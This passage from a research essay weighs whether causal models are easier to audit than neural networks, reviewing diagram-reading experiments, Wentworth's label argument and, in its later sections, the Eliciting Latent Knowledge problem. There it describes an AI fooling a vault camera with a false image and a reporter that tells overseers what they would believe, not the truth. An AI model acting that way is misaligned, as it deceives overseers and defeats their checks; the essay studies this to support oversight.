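On a question about managing type 2 diabetes, by contrast, a diagram helped people who didn't have the disease, raising the share who answered correctly from 69.9% to 86.6%. Accuracy was lower with the diagram among people who had the disease, but there were only 23 of them and the difference was not significant. When Zheng and colleagues repeated both questions with new participants, the diagram again reduced accuracy on the weight question and increased it on the diabetes question. It changed people's confidence in the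 same directions.

The researchers suspected that people struggle to combine a diagram with what they already believe, and a further experiment gave this some support. On invented problems about switches, robots and telepathic aliens, about which nobody had prior beliefs, participants with diagrams got 81% of the answers right, so they could evidently follow arrows. On a question about retirement savings, causal information cut accuracy from 70.3% to 58.0%, whether or not people had investing experience. But on a new diabetes question, the diagram no longer gave people without the disease a significant advantage, so unfamiliarity with a subject doesn't guarantee that a diagram will help.

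On the invented problems, people did better with diagrams than with plain text describing the same arrows when several causes overlapped (81.1% against 69.4%), but they did better with text for a simple chain of causes (78.6% against 70.2%). A causal diagram therefore does not have a general advantage even over text.

Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, examined why people have trouble using causal information on familiar subjects. They asked 337 people four questions about health and money and had them explain their answers. Accuracy was again highest with no information, at 61.6%, compared with 53.5% for text and 50.1% for diagrams. People considered side effects, their own preferences and how hard a change would be to keep up, none of which the diagrams covered. Among people who saw a diagram, those who said they had relied only on the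 information provided tended to do better. This analysis was exploratory, but it raises a concern about using diagrams for auditing, because auditors are supposed to bring outside knowledge and check the diagram against it.

### How much detail helps

Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, compared a full diagram with a small one that contained only the causal path needed for the question. In a separate experiment, they kept the full diagram and coloured the relevant path orange. The full diagrams for the twelve everyday topics, such as buying a house or giving to charity, each had 12 variables and 12 to 16 arrows. The table gives the share of target answers in four of their experiments.

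| What people saw | Body weight | Twelve topics | Twelve topics, with highlighting | Twelve topics, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diagram | 68% | 59% | 66% | 54% |
| Full diagram | 68% | 60% | 65% | 59% |
| Relevant path only | 84% | 73% | – | 75% |
| Full diagram, path highlighted | – | – | 81% | – |
| Relevant path plus two variables | – | – | – | 63% |

Small diagrams helped people even on familiar subjects, but full diagrams were no better than having no diagram. Adding just two variables and two arrows to a small diagram removed most of its benefit. Kleinberg and Marsh conclude that people mainly struggle to work out which part of a diagram matters. Highlighting that part of the full diagram helped, though it added no information. If people were struggling mainly to reconcile the diagram with their beliefs, highlighting shouldn't have helped much. But highlighting made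 no significant difference on invented problems about dancing aliens, where the relevant part should have been just as hard to find, which weakens this argument.

*Treating symptoms or root causes* (2026) argues that the extra variables were pure clutter because participants only had to find the one correct answer. It adds that in other tasks, a wider diagram might help people compare interventions. This objection is reasonable for the full diagrams but too strong for the experiment with two added variables. Kleinberg and Marsh chose some of those variables to help rule out a wrong answer, and people still did worse. In the charity question, for example, the added path showed that public recognition encourages donations, which counted against the option of keeping all donations anonymous.

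Whoever drew the small diagrams already knew the answer, an advantage an auditor would not have. Trimming a diagram can also influence the reader's answer. One question concerned a man who wanted to lose weight. Without a diagram, 96% of people told him to add vegetables to his recipes and 1% told him to fast-forward through the commercials. Among people shown only a three-variable chain from food advertising through diet to weight, 55% chose the vegetables and 44% the commercials. Kleinberg and Marsh don't call either answer wrong, but whoever chooses which part of a model an auditor sees could evidently influence the verdict.

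Two newer papers also suggest that a graph's benefit depends on the task and the amount of detail. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring*, built a tool that presents the same causal facts as graphs, direct explanations and stories. They found the clearest advantage in working out what to adjust for when estimating a total effect. *Graphionale* (2026) used graphs of a language model's stated reasoning, which are not causal models. Its participants complained about branching, and the paper proposes that adding nodes helps up to a point and then hurts.

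### Noticing a mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the most careful work on whether transparency exposes errors. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The model was a linear regression, which predicts an apartment's price by adding up a fixed amount of money for each feature. It used either two features or eight, and participants saw either the amounts or a black box. Everybody saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

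People who could see inside the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. They were no more inclined to follow it on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their own estimates. One unusual apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and ignored how few bedrooms there were, so its price was much too high. Participants who could see the $350,000 corrected the price less than those who saw only a black box. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

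The likely reason is information overload. In the fourth experiment, the researchers added a note saying that certain apartments were unusual, and the difference between the clear and black-box models essentially disappeared. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a clear model then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Auditors could adopt both measures with little effort, by writing down what they expect before opening the model and by having software flag unusual cases.

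The error resembles one that an auditor of a causal diagram would have to catch, because the model left out something that mattered and anyone who read it could see that. But the model was a regression, not a causal model, and the participants were members of the public with no training in auditing. The experiments by Zheng, Kleinberg and their colleagues did use causal diagrams, but the diagrams were meant to be correct, and participants were asked to use them, not to look for errors. None of those experiments shows how often people would notice a reversed arrow between alarm and pressure.

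### From a dozen variables to thousands

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that gave readers an explicit causal model and a neural model of equal accuracy. Researchers could run one by copying the design of the apartment experiments. Two groups of engineers would see the same predictions for the pressure vessel. One group would also get the causal diagram, and the other would get a neural network and the best available tools for inspecting it. The researchers would build the same false assumption into both models and count how many people in each group found it.

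The evidence so far suggests that small diagrams with labelled variables can help people make predictions and choices, particularly when somebody has already picked out the relevant part. How much of the benefit comes from the labels is a separate question. Where researchers reported the size of their diagrams, none had more than 14 variables, and in Kleinberg and Marsh's work the benefit disappeared at 12 variables.

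Causal models get harder to check as they grow, because an auditor looking for missing arrows has to consider every pair of variables. A model with 12 variables has 66 pairs, while one with 1,000 has 499,500, which would take about four working years to check at a minute each. Zhang and colleagues say that even hundreds of variables remain a challenge for their method. *Visual Analytics for Causal Reasoning from Real-World Health Data* (2025) warns that a causal graph of patient records with thousands of dimensions could be an incomprehensible "hairball" to most users.

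An auditor wouldn't have to look at the whole drawing, however. Because the arrows are explicit, software can find every variable with a path leading to an outcome such as a rupture, without knowing in advance which one matters. This could automate some of what the orange highlighting did by hand. It helps less when the variables are densely connected. If 900 of the 1,000 have a path to the rupture, the auditor still has 900 variables to read about.

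## How far readability depends on the names and concepts in a model

Anyone reading the diagram of the pressure vessel relies on the words "pressure", "alarm" and "rupture" as well as on the arrows. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the words do most of the work. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, he uses Pearl's sprinkler diagram to argue that causal models only look easier to read than neural networks. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

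1. The mathematics of a causal model does not depend on its labels.
2. Without the labels, the sprinkler model is a graph of unnamed nodes.
3. Interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world.
4. Making those connections is as hard for a causal model as for a neural network.
5. Therefore, causal models are no more interpretable than neural networks.

The conclusion depends heavily on premise 4, which Wentworth asserts more than he argues for.

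### What a label adds

Premise 1 is true of the calculations. Wentworth points out that the same code could model his sleep. Season would affect room temperature and exercise, both of which would affect how well he sleeps, and sleep would affect his productivity the next day. Renaming the variables changes none of the numbers. If V3 is the old sprinkler variable, setting it to "off" still gives a 25% chance that V5 is true.

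But a label can also record where a variable's values come from. If the "sprinkler" values come from a sensor on the valve and the "season" values from a calendar, an auditor can inspect the sensor. Someone given the model with random strings for labels would not know which instrument to connect to which node, and could not use the model to predict anything about a real pavement.

Such a label can still be wrong. Suppose the water company shuts off the supply while the valve is open. The sensor reports that the sprinkler is on, but no water comes out. The node has represented the valve all along, but its name hid this as long as water flowed whenever the valve was open. Wentworth thinks large computer programs have the same problem, because variables often come to represent something other than what their names suggest, and that this causes many ordinary bugs.

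He even suggests we may be lucky that deep learning has overtaken the alternatives. People may assume they know what a node called "sprinkler" means, but nobody assumes that about an unlabelled neuron. The apartment-price experiments give this worry some indirect support, since people who could see a model's workings corrected its bad prediction less than people who saw a black box. But those experiments did not vary the names, so they can't show that names in particular cause overconfidence.

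### What remains when the names are gone

Premise 2 is also true, but a reader can still interpret the structure of the unnamed graph and see, for instance, that V1 affects V5 only through V4.

Swapping V2 and V3, the old rain and sprinkler variables, leaves the graph unchanged, so the arrows alone do not distinguish them. The probability tables do, because the change in V1 that makes one more likely makes the other less likely, but they do not show which one is rain. A reader who knows that V4 is wet pavement could make a reasonable guess, because few things wet a pavement and one of them varies with the seasons in a way that fits the tables. Structure therefore helps people recover names if they already know a few.

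A few names may be enough for some safety checks. The builders of an AI system that operates valves generally know which outputs control the valves and which variable records a rupture, because they connected them. If the causal model linking the two is explicit and correct, an auditor can check whether any path of arrows leads from a valve to a rupture, even if the variables in between have no known names. If there is no path, the valve cannot cause a rupture.

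A neural network also has structure without names, in the trivial sense that its connections are visible, but most networks are dense. Two fully connected layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them, and each unit in the second layer can depend on every unit in the first. A causal graph with 1,000 variables and three parents for each has only 3,000 arrows. Much of the information in a causal diagram comes from its missing arrows, which show where one variable has no direct effect on another, and a dense network has hardly any missing connections.

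### Whether interpreting means naming

To support premise 3, Wentworth says that research on a neural network succeeds when, for example, it finds a neuron that reliably responds to trees. The equivalent for a causal model would be to ignore a node's label and work out what the node corresponds to. He considers these the same problem.

This is naming interpretability, but people also want other things from an interpretation. A programmer who recognises that some unfamiliar code performs a Fourier transform can replace it with a tested library function, whatever signal it transforms. The programmer understands an important part of the program without connecting it to anything in the world.

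A handwritten tree detector might look for green pixels. Wentworth would not call it interpretable as a tree detector, because it tracks greenness rather than trees. In another sense it is interpretable, because anyone who reads the code can predict that it will miss a bare oak. Disagreement over whether it is interpretable is mostly about what the word means. To foresee the failure, an auditor needs both the structure (the program counts green pixels) and at least one correct name (this number measures greenness).

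Wentworth's definition is too narrow, but a definition that left out names would be worse. An auditor who knows only that an action would raise V812 and so double the probability of V94 can't tell whether to approve it. The structure is useful for safety only if the auditor can connect one of those variables to harm.

### Whether naming is equally hard in both

Premise 4 draws the strongest objections, one of which concerns size. In a review of Wentworth's post, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, supposes that deep learning needs N unlabelled parameters to solve some problem and a probabilistic program needs M, with M much smaller. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, he says, the probabilistic program is obviously easier to interpret. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, he says, neither is interpretable, and calling one a thousand times smaller gives the wrong impression. Reading the smaller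 model at one second per parameter would take more than 31,000 years.

M may be smaller, because a system that keeps its causal model separate from its planner can store the facts once and work out their consequences when needed, while a network trained end to end may store many of the consequences as well. The rules of chess are shorter than a good chess policy for the same reason. We don't know how much smaller a causal model of the whole world would be. Where a process is complicated and the data are rich, a flexible probabilistic model may need about as many parameters as a network.

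Another objection is that a Bayes net comes with a known inference procedure. If researchers studied a neural network for years and found that it was running a standard algorithm for Bayesian inference on an enormous unlabelled Bayes net, they would count this as major progress, even if they could not name a single node. Somebody who builds a Bayes net has this knowledge from the start. In the sprinkler model, a reader can use published rules to follow each step as the observation "V3 is off" changes the probabilities of V1, then V2, and then V4 and V5.

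When a commenter put this argument to Wentworth, he partly accepted it, calling it decent. He added that a neural network and a Bayes net look much alike if one leaves out the inference procedure, because both are circuits that limit which parts can directly affect which. The advantage is also smaller in practice because exact inference in a large Bayes net usually takes too much computation. If engineers train a neural network to approximate it, the computation becomes opaque again, even though the graph is still readable.

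The most important objection is that models get their variables in different ways:

| Where a variable comes from | How anybody knows what it stands for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody measures it | By inspecting the measurement | The state of a valve, from a sensor |
| Somebody defines it in code | By reading the code that sets it | The number infected in an epidemic simulator |
| A learning algorithm invents it | By investigating it afterwards | A hidden node in a learned causal model, or a neuron |

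Wentworth's argument is strong for the last row and weak for the other two. Most of the causal models that people admire for their clarity use measured or defined variables, and neurons almost never correspond to such variables. He answers that a fair comparison needs a causal model with the same abilities as a large neural network. Nobody can write one by hand, so it would have to learn most of its variables, and those would have no names.

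That answer is fair when the causal model has to replace the network. It is weaker when the causal model is a separate tool for checking one plant or one decision, since such a model needs far fewer abilities. People have also written very large models by hand, including the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates light, and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. No single person understands all of Unity, but its engineers can find and fix a fault because people wrote it in parts, each with a stated purpose. A learned model isn't written that way, so we can't infer from Unity how readable one of the same size would be.

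Named inputs do not guarantee a readable model. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) makes this point about linear models, which many people regard as the most transparent kind. If a much more predictive feature such as blood glucose is added, the model shifts weight onto it from the features it used before. When many features are correlated, one that should count in favour of a prediction can get a negative weight. A reader can therefore know what every input is and still misinterpret its weight.

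Together, these objections refute the claim in Wentworth's title, but not the weaker claim that causal form makes a model's dependencies easier to follow without supplying the meanings of learned variables. Byrnes proposes a title closer to this weaker claim, saying that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too. He would also have distinguished today's probabilistic programs, which have a handful of understandable parameters, from ones scaled up to general intelligence, which he expects to have billions of unlabelled nodes.

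### Whether the world is what makes models hard to read

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that if a causal model of everything would also be a mess, neural networks may not be what makes a model hard to understand. The title refers to a common complaint on LessWrong, associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that deep learning produces "giant inscrutable matrices" and that researchers should look for something easier to understand.

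1a3orn doubts that an easier alternative exists. Every generally intelligent system so far, natural or artificial, has consisted of many simple connected units, and decades of attempts to build one without them have failed. Matrices may be the easiest of these systems to study. Biological neurons fire at irregular times, and measuring the strength of a single connection in living tissue can take a lot of work. A researcher can copy every weight in a digital network exactly and rerun the same computation as often as necessary.

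1a3orn then argues that the difficulty comes from the subject matter. A model that predicts all of human writing has to represent whatever people write about, including things that do, might or could not exist. Any other kind of model that predicted text as well as GPT-4, the leading language model at the time, would therefore also be very hard to understand at first. 1a3orn cites successes in reading matrices as evidence that the matrices themselves are not the obstacle. Researchers have fully worked out some small networks, found neurons for concepts as abstract as Pokémon and Catholicism, and edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

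This evidence doesn't show whether readability depends on a model's subject or its form. The networks that researchers fully understood had simple subjects, but they were also small, so their size could explain the success just as well. To find out, researchers would have to train a causal model and a neural network on the same subject until they predicted equally well, then compare how long people took to understand each. Predicting that both would be difficult doesn't rule out one being ten times harder than the other.

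The world may be simpler than the networks that model it. *Why Not Sparse Hierarchical Graph Learning* (2025) accepts that the true causal structure of reality appears to be sparse and hierarchical, so that a few simple nodes can account for rich sensory input. If so, some of a dense network's complexity comes from the way it represents the world. But the essay still defends dense networks, arguing that attempts to learn the sparse graph directly work worse in practice.

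Forcing a network to be sparse runs into a similar problem. According to *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, weak pressure towards sparsity leaves the system almost as messy as before, strong pressure severely impairs it, and useful levels of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less compute-efficient. The underlying diagnosis is that a system looks messy to anyone who lacks the concepts in which it would look orderly, and that sparsity is only a rough substitute for those concepts. A method that found the right concepts might therefore avoid much of this inefficiency, but nobody has such a method.

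In August 2025, LessWrong members again debated whether opacity had always been inevitable. Much of the debate concerned simple facts, such as that tyres are usually black. No programmer could type in every such fact, so any capable AI has to learn them, and what it learns will be enormous. The learning procedure might be short and clear, but that was already true of GPT-3.

One participant cited a theorem by the AI researcher Shane Legg, which shows, roughly, that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given level of complexity must be about that complex. No tiny program can therefore learn everything, but a long program can still be readable if it is well organised. People can find things in an encyclopedia, for example, even though it is much longer than anyone can remember.

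Those who had hoped for a readable alternative could settle for a system that might learn a billion concepts but store each in a known format and with a known role in its reasoning, so that an engineer could look up any of them. Others were content with an opaque world model as long as people could read the AI's goals and confirm that they were good, but this still requires somebody to find the parts of the world model that the goals refer to. For example, an instruction to keep a diamond safe does nothing unless some part of the world model represents the diamond.

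### The vault and the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines what happens when nobody can find what an AI knows within its model of the world. Its example is an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The building has a camera and a vast number of devices for stopping thieves, which are too complicated for people to operate.

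The AI contains a predictor, which takes the camera's recent video and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted videos this second model rates highly. Those actions might protect the diamond, but they might instead swap it for a fake or put a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, because the predicted video would look just as good.

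Christiano and colleagues favour adding more cameras, which would help. But an AI that searches through enough plans might find one that fools every camera, and they don't want safety to depend on the owner endlessly improving the sensors to keep up with the AI. They would like to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there. To predict that a thief's tampering will make the camera show a diamond, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. Getting the predictor to report such facts is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

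"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes in its main test case, the SmartVault, that the AI's predictor works by inference in a Bayes net. Some nodes might represent something as broad as whether the diamond is in the room, and others something as narrow as the voltage on a wire. The case is deliberately simple. According to the report, a real predictor is unlikely to be this tidy, and a messier one would probably make the problem harder. The difficulties it finds do not depend on the direction of the arrows, so they would arise equally in a causal Bayes net. This makes the SmartVault a useful test for explicit causal models, since the AI already has variables, arrows and a known inference procedure.

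### Two reporters that agree on every training example

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that sees the predictor's internal values and answers questions in ordinary language. Its trainers would train it on situations simple enough for people to know the right answer. For example, they could have a weak AI operate the vault, so that anyone would notice if it tampered with the camera. They would hope that the reporter also answers correctly in situations that people can't judge.

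Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training could produce. They treat the world model of the people who label the examples as another Bayes net. The **direct translator** converts what the predictor has inferred into the human model's terms. Suppose the predictor has a node for each position in space that records what is there, while the human model has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The translator searches the positions for the diamond, then picks the value that matches its location.

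The **human simulator** ignores the predictor's inferences about the diamond. It takes only the video and the actions, including the predicted part of the video, and works out what a person would conclude from them. Writing v for the whole video, v₁ for its first part, a for the actions and z for the predictor's internal variables, the two reporters base their answers on different quantities:

$$\text{direct translator: } f(z), \text{ with } z \text{ inferred from } P_{\text{AI}}(z \mid v_1, a)$$

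$$\text{human simulator: } P_{\text{human}}(\text{diamond in vault} \mid v, a)$$

The following cases show how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| What happens | Used in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it and clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | Yes | No | No |
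| The AI lets it go and feeds the camera a perfect false image | No | No | Yes |

The reporters give the same answers in every training case, so their training scores are equal and can't be used to choose between them. They disagree only in the last case, which is the one that matters. If the trained reporter is the human simulator, the AI again has a reason to fool the camera, because anything that fools people also makes the reporter give the wrong answer.

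Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse because they lead training to favour a human simulator over a translator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get 20 wrong in a consistent way, perhaps because a certain reflection looks like a diamond. A perfect human simulator makes the same mistakes and matches every label, while a perfect translator gives the correct answers and so fails to match 20.

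None of this shows that training with perfect labels would produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would most naturally learn translation, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. They look for methods that succeed in the worst case, so they reject any method with a conceivable failure. Their argument shows that good training scores don't guarantee honesty, but not how often a reporter would go wrong in practice.

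### Better labels and their limits

Better labels might separate the two reporters, and Christiano and colleagues try three ways of getting them. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to deceive other people, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks those and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives a wrong answer in training, and the translator does not.

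Training could instead produce a reporter that imitates a far more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter does as well as the translator on every example the operator can devise. It fails when the AI uses something outside human knowledge, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to a person.

AI assistants could also help people do science until they understand whatever the predictor does. But training a network to predict how proteins fold may be much cheaper than training one to explain why each protein folds as it does. If so, developers who insist on explanations will fall behind those who don't, so ARC is looking for a method that adds only a little to the cost of training.

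The last attempt is to search for the change to people's own Bayes net that would let them predict best, and have them adopt it. This would work if the search added knowledge about transistors and left the nodes for "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, though, the best Bayes net has no such nodes, so people who adopted it could predict the video very well but could not use it to tell whether the diamond had been stolen.

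### When the model has no node for the diamond

Christiano and colleagues call this last failure ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts a model or person uses to describe the world. They treat ontology identification, the problem of finding the correspondence between the AI's concepts and human ones, as a crucial part of ELK.

A mild mismatch is easy to construct with the pressure vessel. Suppose that a learned causal model stores two variables, u and w, which happen to equal

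$$u = \text{pressure} + \text{temperature}, \qquad w = \text{pressure} - \text{temperature}$$

with both quantities on a standard scale. The model can predict ruptures perfectly well, and an auditor can read all its arrows. But no node represents pressure. To find it, the auditor has to discover that pressure is half of u + w. Interventions change shape too. Raising the pressure by one unit means raising both u and w by one, while raising u alone by two units means raising the pressure and the temperature by one each. An auditor who took u for the pressure would misread both what the model predicts and what a proposed action does.

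One line of algebra fixes the problem in this case. But if the predictor instead represents the vault using unfamiliar physics, "the diamond is in the vault" might correspond to a complicated function of millions of variables, and a person shown the wrong function might be unable to tell. Even a complete causal graph of the model, with every arrow correct, would not let the owner check whether the diamond is there.

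Christiano and colleagues offer a more hopeful case, in which aliens hand over the program that simulates our universe, along with a display that turns its output into video. Discovering the program's rules from scratch might have taken people thousands of years. With the program running, they could compare its inner workings with the familiar scenes on the display, and the right correspondence might be obvious once they found it. But Christiano and colleagues want a procedure for recognising the right correspondence in any Bayes net, and a feeling that everything fits is not such a procedure. A naive search for a reporter could return the human simulator, which also matches the familiar scenes.

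They also consider training pressures that might favour the direct translator without better labels, and conclude that the ones they tried are insufficient. For instance, a penalty on complicated reporters favours the translator only if translating is simpler than imitating a person, which it might not be if the predictor is very strange.

The SmartVault example is also relevant to Wentworth's point about labels. Suppose engineers give their causal model a node called "diamond in vault" and train it on human judgements. The node may come to represent either the diamond or whether a person watching the video would believe the diamond is there. Both fit the training data, and the label is the same in either case. Yoshua Bengio's proposal to have networks name their variables in natural language would also have to deal with this ambiguity.

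### What Friedl and colleagues prove

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to restate the argument about reporters, which had been informal for several years, and proves several results. Its running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody measures sunshine, so it is a latent variable for the developers, and they can't reward the AI according to whether the sun was shining.

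An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the AI believes. More exactly, an answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if no other value is more probable according to the AI's own model, given what the AI observes:

$$P_{\text{AI}}(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \ge P_{\text{AI}}(Y = y' \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every } y'$$

Suppose the station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". An AI that knows about the fault and thinks wind is 60% likely is honest if it reports wind, even if the day turns out to be calm. Friedl and colleagues show that honest answers and true answers coincide for an AI that is capable enough and has enough information, because its best guesses are then always correct. Developers might therefore be able to get honest answers from such an AI by rewarding true ones.

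The theorems that follow explain why this may fail. They concern "robustly capable" agents, which act optimally under every change in conditions they are tested on. An evaluator, a person or a machine, rewards the answers it believes are correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, as with the 20 mislabelled videos, every robustly capable agent will imitate the evaluator, so none will be honest.

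The main theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent judges whether code is correct. A human engineer labels every training example accurately but would miss subtle faults planted in harder code. An agent that predicts whether code is correct and one that predicts what the engineer would say therefore do equally well in training. If the training method doesn't favor some robustly capable agents over others, it may produce the one that predicts what the engineer would say.

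The word "impossibility" in the paper's title is stronger than this result. The theorem shows that training may produce the wrong agent, but not how likely this is. It also doesn't rule out a training method that favors one capable agent over another. A network's architecture might make translation easier to learn than imitation, or developers might reward an agent based on its internals as well as what it says. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. This makes reading a model's internals more valuable, but developers also need to know what those internals represent.

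The theorems also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. They therefore don't address ontology mismatch. Shared concepts don't guarantee honest answers, since the ambiguity between honesty and imitation arises even with them. Without shared concepts, it is unclear what an honest answer would be, and Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean for an agent to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its own model of the world.

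An explicit causal model could avoid part of this problem. If the AI plans with a model that has a node for the diamond, and somebody has verified what the node represents, the owner can read the node without a trained reporter. The reading is only as reliable as that verification, which has to cover situations that people can't judge by looking.

### Whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

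Ontology mismatch will be less serious if an AI's concepts tend to resemble human ones. Wentworth, though sceptical about labels, is the main proponent of one reason for optimism, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the world favours certain concepts, that people use many of them, and that a wide range of other learning systems would come to use them too.

The idea is that most details of a thing have no effect on anything far away from it, and the few that do can be summarised briefly. A gas contains a huge number of molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict how it will push on a piston. Temperature is also redundant, in that measuring it anywhere in a tank gives about the same answer, while the position of a molecule can be learned only from that molecule. Any system with limited memory that has to predict pistons, whether a person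 or a neural network, should therefore track the temperature and forget the positions.

If this is right, a predictor trained on the SmartVault would probably have something close to a concept of a diamond, because a hard object that stays in one piece as it moves is a very efficient summary of what its atoms will do. Ontology identification would then mean searching for something known to exist. The hypothesis would help causal models and neural networks equally, since it concerns which variables a system learns, not whether the system draws arrows between them.

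The Pokémon and Catholicism neurons that 1a3orn mentions come from a network trained on images together with text that people had written. The human concepts were already in the training data, so these neurons are weak evidence that networks form such concepts on their own. A network trained only on physical measurements would provide a better test, because its training data would contain no human words.

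Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the research behind the hypothesis in 2023 and found substantial gaps. The mathematical results did not establish the central claims about which concepts different minds would learn, several arguments were imprecise, and researchers had run few experiments. The worst-case reasoning of Christiano and colleagues raises a further doubt, because a concept can be efficient for a mind with human limits but unnecessary for one with more memory and better instruments. A predictor that could track every region of space separately would have less need for a node representing "diamond".

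Even a well-supported version of the hypothesis might not cover the concepts that matter most for safety. Temperature and solid objects summarise physical facts that would exist without people, but whether somebody has stolen the diamond depends on who owns it and whether the owner agreed to part with it. A predictor could forecast every frame of the video without distinguishing a theft from an authorised removal that looks the same.

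## What can be recovered when a causal model is learned from data

Even if an AI and its auditor share the same concepts, the causal arrows between those concepts can be wrong. A person who draws a causal model by hand can justify each arrow from their knowledge of the subject. An algorithm that learns the arrows relies only on the data and its built-in assumptions, and many different graphs often fit the data equally well. The learned graph can therefore be easy to read but wrong about the effect of an action. Researchers treat this as a problem of identifiability, which is whether the data and stated assumptions determine a model's variables or arrows uniquely or only narrow them to a set of alternatives.

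### One correlation, three causal models

Suppose that X has mean 0 and variance 1, and that

$$Y = 0.8X + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise variance } 0.36$$

where X and the noise are independent and normally distributed. Y then has mean 0 and variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its correlation with X is 0.8.

If the arrow is reversed, so that Y has variance 1 and X equals 0.8Y plus noise of variance 0.36, the model produces exactly the same joint distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish the two models. A third model has no arrow between X and Y. Instead, a hidden variable H with variance 1 causes both, and each equals about 0.894H plus its own noise of variance 0.2. X and Y again have variance 1 and correlation 0.8.

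| Model | Mean of Y on observing X = 2 | Mean of Y under do(X = 2) | Mean of X under do(Y = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Y → X | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| X ← H → Y | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

If X is a heater setting and Y is the pressure in a vessel, an auditor who reads the second or third graph will conclude that turning up the heater doesn't affect the pressure. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal this mistake, because the arithmetic is correct.

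The tie between the first two models depends on the normal distribution, and other kinds of noise can break it. For example, let X be the roll of a die, and let Y be the roll plus 1 if a coin lands heads, or just the roll if it lands tails. The noise from the coin is independent of X. In the other direction, Y = 4 leaves two possible rolls but Y = 1 leaves only one, so X can't equal a function of Y plus noise that is independent of Y. If we assume that noise is always added independently of the cause, we can conclude that X causes Y. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) lists several conditions that make the direction recoverable, including linear effects with non-normal noise, strictly nonlinear effects with additive noise, and noise variances that are equal or known in advance. An auditor who accepts an arrow learned this way also accepts one of these assumptions.

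### What observation alone can settle

Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independencies among the variables. *Counting Markov Equivalence Classes for DAG models on Trees* (Radhakrishnan, Solus and Uhler, 2017) gives a simple test. The graphs must connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and have the same "immoralities", places where two variables with no arrow between them both point at a third. Without extra assumptions, observational data can narrow the graph down only to a class of equivalent graphs.

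In Pearl's sprinkler diagram, rain and the sprinkler both point at wet pavement and no arrow joins them, so observation can settle the direction of those two arrows. It can also settle the arrow from wet to slippery, because reversing it would create new immoralities (pairs of unjoined causes that share an effect). But observation can't settle the arrows between season and rain or between season and sprinkler. The season might cause both, or the arrows might run rain → season → sprinkler, or sprinkler → season → rain. A person can rule out the last two, since neither rain nor sprinklers change the season, but an algorithm that gets five unlabelled columns of numbers can't. If it picked the graph with sprinkler → season → rain, it would predict a 34% chance of slippery pavement after somebody turns the sprinkler off, instead of the correct 25%.

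Even this requires two assumptions. **Causal sufficiency** means that the data include every common cause of two or more of the variables. The hidden variable H violates this assumption. **Faithfulness** means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel.

Suppose turning up the heater raises the vessel's pressure by one unit, but also makes a controller add enough coolant to lower it by one unit. Heater and pressure are then uncorrelated in the logs, so an algorithm that assumes faithfulness deletes the arrow between them. The auditor would then think the heater harmless even when the coolant pump is broken. Reisach and colleagues point out that faithfulness can't be tested, and that exact cancellation is improbable when the effect sizes are independent of one another. That improbability is less reassuring for a controlled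 plant, because engineers choose the controller's response to cancel the disturbance.

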